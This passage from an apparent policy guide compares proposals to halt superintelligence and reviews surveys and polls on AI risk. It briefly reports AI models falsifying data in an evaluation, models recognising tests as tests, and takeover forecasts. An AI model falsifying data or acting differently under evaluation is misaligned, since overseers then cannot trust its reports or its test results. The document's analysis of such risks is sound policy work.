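- **Research.** Governments ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.
- **Enforcement.** Members can impose sanctions on a country that breaks the rules, then sabotage its projects, and use force as a last resort. They can also do this to a country that never signed.

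The training limit is about a twentieth of the compute that outsiders think GPT-4 took to train, and perhaps a thousandth of what today's frontier models take. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train the next generation.

The chip limit fits the training limit reasonably well, because 16 H100s running continuously would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the chips cost only as much as a house in an expensive city, so the rule would affect university departments and quite small companies.

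This proposal has the best answers here to the five questions for judging a proposal. Scher and his colleagues thought it would work technically if governments adopted it at once. They also said the political will did not exist, and that better AI or new training methods could make it less effective. Models have improved a great deal since they wrote that a year or so ago.

### What better methods do to a fixed cap

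A cap on compute weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If training efficiency triples each year, then after one year a developer at the cap can train a model that would have needed 3 times as much compute when the cap began. After two years the figure is 9 times, and after three years it is 27 times.

With the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, that means a legal model in the third year could match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. To hold ability steady, governments would have to cut the cap by the same factor, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Tripling is a plausible assumption, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

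The table shows how much depends on that rate. The last column gives the time until a developer could legally match a model that initially needed 1,000 times the cap, roughly the level of today's frontier models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the cap allows after three years | Years until it allows 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times the original cap | 6.3 |
| 2 times | 8 times | 10 |
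| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 17 |
| 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 38 |

This is why the MIRI draft bans research as well as large training runs. If the research ban cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the same cap would last nearly three times as long. The cap would also slow research somewhat, since engineers test many of their ideas on large clusters. But existing models would stay in use, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests they are already good at helping with this kind of research.

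### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one.

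Sanders and Casar's official bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

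The penalties are far heavier than in any of the state laws. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office compares these penalties to the existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The threat of prison might work well on engineers, because they would bear the punishment themselves rather than pass it on to shareholders. But prosecutors and juries may be more reluctant to use a severe penalty in a doubtful case, and definitions this broad would make many cases doubtful.

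Several employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, would not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

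The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would still need Republican votes to pass it.

It was Sanders's second attempt that year to stop something until better rules existed. His bill of March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would have stopped new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This conditional halt is unusual because Congress would both impose it and have to meet its condition. It gives companies that want to build a reason to support some AI law, though perhaps a weak one.

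### The civil society moratorium

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts asked for a global moratorium on 29 September 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They work on issues including labour rights, racial justice, the environment and digital rights. They mention extinction in one sentence and say more about fraud, surveillance, weapons, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth.

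Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces a joint statement that proposes the broadest halt in this section. Under its terms, companies must stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI immediately, and governments must enforce this and start negotiating a treaty. Investors must stop financing frontier AI, disclose how much they have already put in, and press the companies they own to comply. No other proposal here gives investors a role, which seems an oversight given how much outside money frontier companies need.

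The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against international standards for safety and human rights. Certification must cover containment and shutdown.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies must prevent human rights and environmental harm, and executives can face criminal charges if they don't.
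4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway recursive self-improvement.
5. Strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The first condition depends on standards that no international body has written and on tests that models increasingly detect as tests. A legislature could meet the second in a few months. Under the fourth, the general moratorium would end only once a narrower ban had replaced part of it, so the proposal combines a moratorium with a ban.

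The statement defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Its moratorium could therefore stop the sale of models that millions of people already use at work, which would hurt people straight away. The signatories presumably think this harm is worth it, but they don't discuss it. The 2023 pause, by contrast, would have left every existing product on sale.

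### Christiano's pause on algorithms

Christiano wants a narrower and more immediate halt. In the original interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 16 November 2026), he said companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development continues at its present pace. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

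His argument for starting with security goes roughly like this:

1. AI could soon improve so quickly that people lose control of it partway through.
2. A company that notices this will need to stop.
3. If a rival has stolen the model or the methods, the rival can carry on, and stopping becomes much harder.
4. So companies should secure their work before they reach that point, and slow down until they have.

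This is a good argument even for someone who thinks his forecast is far too high, because the precaution is useful whenever the danger comes. Its weak point is how long the precaution would take. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suggests that nobody could protect a model running on several cloud services around the world from a determined government. A model used only by a company's staff has at least some chance of being protected. If that's right, Christiano's pause could last a very long time or end with companies keeping their best models to themselves.

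A pause on algorithm research would also be difficult to check. A large training run uses enough electricity to be noticed, but developing a better algorithm may take only a few researchers and a small experiment. A company could also describe almost any improvement as safety research. Chips would keep accumulating during the pause and could be used to run new methods once it ended, just as better algorithms accumulate during a pause on training.

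Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, that any such forecast is a subjective opinion with no model behind it. He also said that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" (Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Very roughly, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence this year and even odds of a takeover if it comes would give about 17%. That is consistent with his statement to Patel that the risk over the next year is nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed.

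Two recent developments influenced Christiano's view: METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, and a burst of mathematical results from AI in October, which he thinks outdid the previous decade (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)). Both are impressive but come from work that is easy to check. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, so the same leap may not happen there.

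Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and now works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50% (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's estimate is for a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without more chips or data, which is somewhat different from what Christiano estimates. He thinks it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 10 to 20% chance is high enough to require a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty later.

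thezvi, in *AI #194*, makes a sensible point about what to do with such numbers. He thinks superintelligence within a year is a real possibility, but also that people have changed their forecasts too much since METR's report, and he tells readers to be ready for a fairly normal 2029 as well. If nothing dramatic happens by November 2027, a forecast of one in three will not have been refuted, since it gave two chances in three to exactly that.

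| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nothing specified |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Governments agree that development can continue safely | Sanctions, sabotage or force |
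| Sanders–Casar: ban | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" abilities | Only repeal | Prison; companies face the "corporate death penalty" |
| Sanders–Casar: pause | Other advanced AI development | The new department issues its rules | Significant penalties, up to prison in some cases |
| Civil society moratorium | Development, deployment and sale of frontier AI | Five conditions on oversight, disclosure and liability | Left to governments |
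| Christiano | Work on better algorithms | Companies can protect weights and secrets | Nothing specified |

### Whether a halt is possible

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that other companies would carry on if one stopped, as would authoritarian countries if every democracy stopped.

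Amodei's position on feasibility has become harder to defend since September. His third step for pacing the frontier is to try to bring in authoritarian governments, which would require most of the same inspections as a halt. A halt is easier to check in one respect, because inspectors only have to see whether a cluster is idle. So if China would never accept inspections, an international speed limit would fail too. Amodei could reply that a government is more likely to accept a speed limit than a halt, which is plausible. He is also right about the politics for now, since Trump opposes international control of AI.

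The remaining question is desirability, where Amodei disagrees with MIRI about the facts. He expects that companies can make AI safe enough with a year or two of extra work, while MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do it. Someone who shares Amodei's expectation should prefer pacing, but it should seem reckless to anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Countries that don't sign

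The Sanders–Casar bill would pause American development whether or not China did the same, and would direct the government to seek agreements against building superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to pausing first. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. If that is still true, an American pause of a few months would leave the United States ahead, but a two-year pause could let China take the lead.

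Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up during a pause, and not enough about theft. Some of what Chinese companies know comes from studying American models, so a pause might slow them down too. But neither argument would hold for an indefinite halt.

Supporters of a treaty would rather not have one country halt alone. Under the MIRI draft, countries that refuse to join would lose access to advanced chips. A low cap on training compute is easy to break, because someone with 1,000 hidden H100s could train a model past 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. But a low cap leaves a wide margin, since those chips would need decades to train a model at today's frontier, unless better methods reduced the compute required.

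Yudkowsky and Soares accept force as the draft's last resort because they believe a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so a country that holds out threatens all the others. A government that puts the chance at 5% would find it much harder to justify a strike on another country's data centre, especially if that country has nuclear weapons. The draft is therefore more believable as a way of stopping small countries and companies than as a way of stopping the two powers that would have to lead it.

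### Banning something nobody has built

The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can test a system against that description until it exists, and by the time a test showed that the system was illegal, it might be too late.

A workable ban therefore needs a stand-in that inspectors can measure earlier. Legislators often use stand-ins. To prevent dangerous driving, for example, they ban driving above a certain blood alcohol level, knowing that some people over the limit could get home safely. The MIRI draft uses compute, and the Sanders–Casar bill uses abilities.

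The bill's version needs more work. Press reports describe a ban on systems that exceed human ability, but the official summary covers systems that "match or exceed" it across "a broad range" of tasks. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that some models already qualify. The precursor abilities are broader still, since they include the capacity to deceive humans, which a poker program has. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both falsified data in Apollo's test, so a literal reading would ban both, even though Astra hardly ever did it. Congress could fix much of this by requiring a minimum level of danger or by leaving the details to the new department.

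Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out a related problem with slowing down, which is that nobody can measure where the frontier is (ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*). He still prefers the word "pacing" to "pause". His objection is stronger against rules based on ability than against rules based on compute, which a company can count. But a compute rule can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. Using both kinds of rule would catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless work.

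### The power of the enforcers

To enforce the MIRI draft, governments would need to know who owns every sizeable group of AI chips and what the chips are used for. They would also need to control what some scientists may study and publish. An official with those powers could also use them to favour a friendly company or find out what a political opponent was working on.

The precedents for banning research aren't entirely comforting. American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret since 1946, even when someone works them out from public sources. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. AI research would be much harder to contain, because far more people do it and most of it has peaceful uses.

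Supporters of a ban can answer that someone will hold enormous power with or without one. If Christiano is right about what a superintelligence could do, a company or government that controlled one would be more powerful than any inspectorate, assuming anyone could control it. This answer depends on superintelligence being close. If it is fifty years away, inspectors could abuse their power for decades before the danger they were meant to prevent arose. A ban that lapsed unless legislatures renewed it every few years would be a reasonable compromise, although a country that let it lapse could restart the race to build superintelligence.

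### What delay costs

If superintelligence would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die whom it could have saved. The hosts of ChinaTalk discussed how an 18-month pause might delay cancer cures, and Bostrom made the most careful version of this argument in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive will eventually die without superintelligence, he argues, so not building it isn't safe either.

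In his simplest example, people have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they might stop ageing and live about 1,400 years, the average lifespan if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, it lengthens the average life as long as:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97%. The result is startling, particularly from the person who did so much to make people afraid of superintelligence. Bostrom gets it by counting only people alive today. Someone who also cares whether there are future generations will accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a delay would mostly make them wait.

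The example also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas nearly everyone who wants a pause is comparing now with later. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Then a one-year delay saves more of the people now alive than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. For an 18-month delay, the threshold is about 1.1 points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths, both thresholds halve.

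Someone who thinks a takeover is 50% likely should expect a year of careful work to reduce the risk by far more than the 0.75 percentage points needed to justify a one-year pause. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the year's work would have to remove three quarters of it, so the pause is probably a mistake. In either case, the pause saves no one if researchers learn nothing useful about safety during that year.

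Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety improving over time, and they often favour some delay. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly, when researchers can study the system itself. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Christiano also wants companies to be able to pause late, but he doesn't think they could do it yet, because the system might be stolen while they waited. He wants to slow down now partly so that they can pause later.

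How much people would lose from a halt also depends on what it covers. Medical researchers could keep using today's models under the MIRI draft, and Casar says his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A new drug still has to go through trials, which take years however quickly someone designs it. People would lose more right away under the civil society moratorium, because it would take away models that doctors and scientists already use.

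## Finding out how much support a proposal has

Many people have signed the Superintelligence Statement in support of a ban, but the signatures don't show how widespread that support is, because nobody knows how many people read the statement and decided not to sign. Surveys and polls can give a better estimate, provided you know whom the researchers asked and the exact questions they used.

### Why signatures aren't a vote

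To work out what share of experts signed a letter, you'd need to know how many had the chance to sign. More than 16,000 people attended the NeurIPS conference in 2024, according to Bommasani. If 1,000 of them signed a letter calling for a pause, that would be about 6%. The other 94% might disagree, or never have opened the email asking them to sign, or agree but work for a company that would object to their signing. Opponents of a pause could also collect 1,000 signatures from the same attendees, and both groups could truthfully say that a thousand researchers agreed with them.

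Someone who agrees with only half of a letter also has to choose between signing all of it and not signing. The experts on the UN's climate panel, by contrast, meet repeatedly to debate until they agree, and they record any remaining disagreements in their report.

Letters are still good evidence about the people who sign them. For instance, the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took some risk with their employers.

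### A panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, researchers ask a group of experts the same questions several times and show them the group's answers between rounds so that they can reconsider their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 people from 37 countries, which ran from September to November 2025.

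Saeri and colleagues found experts through their own database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a form where people could nominate themselves. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, 20% completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than those who ignore the invitation.

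The experts rated the harm each risk they knew about might cause over the next five years by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the extra efforts, it stayed above 10% for only five. For weapons and cyberattacks, for example, it fell from 21% to 12%.

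"Catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so these aren't p(doom) figures. Those are also very different sizes of disaster. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by their reckoning a million deaths would be about 130 times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

The experts agreed most about who was responsible. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus strictly: more than 60% of answers on their five-point scale had to match the median, and at least 90% had to be within one point of it. For most risks, the panel reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose models were highly or primarily responsible. Governments, regulators and standards bodies got similarly high ratings. Users and the public got much lower ones, although the panel thought they were the most exposed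 to harm.

That is less agreement about policy than it sounds, because someone who wants AI companies to be licensed and someone who wants them to regulate themselves can both give developers five out of five.

The panel disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, especially for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, where there are no past cases to judge from. The experts also had no common priority. Each picked three top concerns from the full list, and only 27% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks.

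Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts which remedies work or specify what the "pragmatic" efforts were, so one expert may have pictured better security at AI companies and another a licensing agency. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore isn't evidence for any particular law. Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, told MIT Sloan that laws and treaties may become necessary because competition discourages companies and governments from slowing down. He may be right, but the panel wasn't asked about that.

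### Experts on particular measures

Readers have to go to smaller surveys for views on remedies. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 50 statements about what AGI developers should do to 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society. They got 51 replies. On average, the respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models.

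The survey is useful as history because several of those practices have since become routine or compulsory. But agreement with all 50 practices doesn't show which ones respondents would choose if they had to. The researchers also picked whom to invite, and they asked what companies should do, not what the law should require them to do.

A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reported how 76 experts assessed 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. They rated incident reports, outside audits before release and risk assessments highest.

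Mandatory measures had less support than voluntary ones in a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results. Over three rounds, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy rated the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They were unsure about most of the categories and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what last.

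Audits were near the top of two surveys and near the bottom of a third. The word "mandatory" probably explains part of the difference. The date may explain some of it too, since the RAND panel answered just as Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI. The panel thought sweeping federal action was unlikely for the next five to ten years, and so far it has been right. But Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits less than a year and a half after the survey, so the panel may have been too pessimistic about the states. The panel also had only 24 people, so categories that were close together could have changed order if one or two people had changed their minds.

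Foreign policy experts don't agree on a remedy either. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report that their respondents agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming. People can agree that governance is failing but disagree about whether the rules are too weak or simply bad.

### People who already work on extinction risk

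*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a February 2026 survey of people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event for leaders in the field that the Centre for Effective Altruism organises. The survey asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The results cover the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers.

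That 25% doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general, because people who put the risk near zero seldom make a career of reducing it and so don't get invited to take the survey. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to a similar question about AI was 5%. The median was 10% among respondents whose version of the question mentioned people being unable to control AI, even though that narrower event can't be more likely. The gap shows how easily wording changes these estimates.

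The Summit survey is a better guide to what this community wants done. Asked where it should put more or fewer resources "on the current margin", 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more to go towards reducing the danger of people using AI to seize power. Respondents leaned very slightly towards putting fewer into preventing misaligned AI from taking over. When they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more money, advocacy and policy came top, and only 15% picked technical safety research.

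Readers of the survey disputed even this. One pointed out that some people may have taken "on the current margin" to mean dividing a fixed budget and others to mean increasing it. He also thought that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk, and that the recommended reading had led them to focus on the danger of human power grabs. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before doing the reading.

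*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, for example, cites the survey to argue that the field should spend more effort on persuading policymakers. Its author runs a think tank that does this work, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

### What the public says

The best polls start with people chosen at random, usually from lists of addresses. Cheaper ones use volunteers who sign up to take surveys online. Pollsters can weight volunteers' answers to match the population by age or past vote, but they can't fully correct for whatever makes someone join a survey panel.

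In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% said the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

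The share of people who want AI to go slower hardly changed, even though the break-ins and Amodei's call to slow down came between the two polls. The share who are content with the pace seems to have grown, but much of that increase may be because the AP-NORC results show almost nobody as undecided.

About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly under half said so about competing with China. Fear of extinction explains only some of this support. In another October poll, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

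Democrats and Republicans may be starting to disagree more about the pace of AI. When YouGov (2026) asked about it around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was too fast. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said so. Trump spent much of the time between the polls arguing against a slowdown, which may explain some of the difference, but the two pollsters also recruit people differently.

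Voters disagree much more about who should oversee AI than about whether to develop it carefully. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, and 8 in 10 preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% the states and 24% Congress. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew finding that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. The 67% may include people who still want the government to regulate AI.

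### What a campaign group's poll adds

In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute itself campaigns for such a pause. A year later, most people in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults preferred to slow AI development down, and very few wanted it stopped altogether, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

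Both results can be right. A pause "until safety is proven" gives a reason for stopping and a condition for resuming, and it covers only advanced AI. Nearly three quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both that and the pause. Many of them probably just wanted more caution.

A poll from another group makes the effect of wording easier to see, because it offered the same ban against different alternatives. The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online volunteer panels in June. Its report, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives these results:

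| Ban on offer | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| The same | Allow them with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

The institute published two figures for the share of voters who would choose a ban, 63% and 21%, so a campaigner for the ban and an opponent could each honestly report the one that suits them. The institute concluded, fairly, that most voters prefer rules to a ban.

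Other results from the poll need more caution. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would want. The institute also found that 82% agreed with the statement that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when it's presented without a drawback or an alternative.

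Most pollsters publish a "topline", a document with the exact questions and all the answers. It's usually a few clicks from the press release, and reading one question in it often shows what a headline leaves out.

### Measures that unite people and measures that divide them

No survey has put all the proposals to all the camps, so the table combines polls, expert panels and what people have asked for in public. The party figures come from the AI Policy Institute poll and are less reliable than those from a random sample.

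| Measure | Signs of support | Where people divide |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting risks and incidents | Sponsors of SB 53; Narayanan and Kapoor; business leaders; disclosure did well with the RAND panel | Which incidents count |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 68% of Democrats, 70% of Republicans; Narayanan and Kapoor | Little open opposition |
| Safety tests before release | 72% of voters in each party; nearly all the experts surveyed in 2023 | Whether a government can block a model that fails |
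| Mandatory standards | 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, against no regulation | The RAND panel and the Trump administration are sceptical |
| Coordinating standards with allies | 55% of Democrats, 49% of Republicans | Trump opposes global regulation |
| Barring states from regulating AI | 16% of voters | The Trump administration wants to limit state laws |
| Halting more powerful AI | Yudkowsky, Soares and many signatories | Most voters prefer standards; Amodei and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose it |

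The measures with the widest support mostly produce information, such as incident reporting by companies and government protection for engineers who speak up. People can support these without first settling how dangerous AI is. Measures that give someone the power to stop a model have less support, because their value depends heavily on whether the danger is real and who holds the power.

Popular measures can also fail to pass. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* notes that few people name AI when pollsters ask for the most important issues, though the number is rising. A legislator can ignore the 86% of voters who want an off-switch for the most powerful AI and lose few votes if hardly any of them choose a candidate on that issue.

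## Testing proposals against different kinds of AI

When a pollster asks whether AI is moving too fast, one person may think of ChatGPT and another of the software used to reject their loan application. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask readers to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When engineers build a better rocket, the media report that vehicles have become faster, and customers call their dealers to ask when they can buy a faster one.

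The same confusion affects proposals, because a rule written for trucks may do nothing about rockets. But while a truck can't turn into a rocket, a company can use one general-purpose model to write code, keep lonely people company and rank job applicants. The kinds of AI below are therefore partly kinds of product and partly kinds of use, and one system can belong to several.

### Six kinds of system, and weapons

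Most of the proposals in this guide are about closed frontier models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. The typical fears are misuse and loss of control. Every request passes through computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have copies. The typical harm is misuse by someone who has stripped out the safeguards. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft treaty, says that stopping people from using models already released isn't feasible, so the treaty would forbid only large amounts of further training.

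An agent typically causes harm by taking an action nobody authorised, and the damage depends on what the agent can access. A model might be harmless in a chat window but become dangerous when given a company's passwords.

Biological design tools are trained on protein or DNA data, and most can't hold a conversation. A researcher specifies a property, such as sticking to a particular virus, and the tool proposes molecules that might have it. The worry is that someone will use such a tool to design a toxin.

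A companion chatbot can do harm without being especially capable. Users may come to depend on it, or it may respond badly to someone in crisis. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Cases like this depend on who uses the product and what the company designed it to encourage.

Some AI systems score people by predicting, for example, whether a borrower will repay or a job applicant will do well. Narayanan and Kapoor think these systems often don't work at all. In one of their examples, software used in Medicare (the American scheme for people over 65) predicted that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurer stopped paying for her care on that basis, although she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. In another, the insurer Allstate wanted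 to use a pricing model in Maryland that would have sharply raised rates for a group in which people over 62 were heavily overrepresented. Maryland refused, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that Allstate uses the tool in at least ten other states.

Better technology may not fix these systems, because the facts that matter aren't in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three defendants of the same age with the same criminal record. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third is eager to finish the crime, but all three would get the same risk score.

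Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, need separate treatment because civilian laws often leave them out. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems that are exclusively for military use. In the United States, AI companies have tried to use contracts to set limits that a law might otherwise set. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract, according to *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026). OpenAI signed its own deal within hours. It said the deal contained similar limits and that it could end the contract if the government broke them, but this right is a weak safeguard if the government can punish a company for using it.

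### Which proposals reach which systems

The table compares these systems with five of the main proposals. "State laws" means the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Kind of system | Amodei's five principles | State laws | EU AI Act | MIRI draft treaty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bans new ones | Partly; no company could pay for a catastrophe |
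| Open-weight models | Before release, if at the frontier | Before release, if very large | Yes, with lighter duties for most | Bans large new ones; old copies remain | Weak; the culprit may be hard to find |
| Agents | Through the underlying model | Through the underlying model | Through the model or a high-risk use | Existing agents remain | Yes, if Congress passes a bill on agents |
| Biological design tools | No | No | Mostly exempt if made only for research | Only the very largest | Weak |
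| Companion chatbots | No | No, but some states have separate laws | Must tell users they are talking to a machine | Existing products remain | Yes |
| Scoring systems | No | No | Yes, but the main duties aren't yet in force | No | Yes, if the victim finds out |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | Excluded | Only if trained above the limit | Rarely |

Most of the gaps follow from what the proposals were meant to cover. Amodei and the state legislators chose their targets by how powerful a model is, so their proposals miss harm that depends on how someone uses a weak one, and they don't claim otherwise. A bank regulator is better placed to deal with unfair loan decisions. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give rejected applicants their reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

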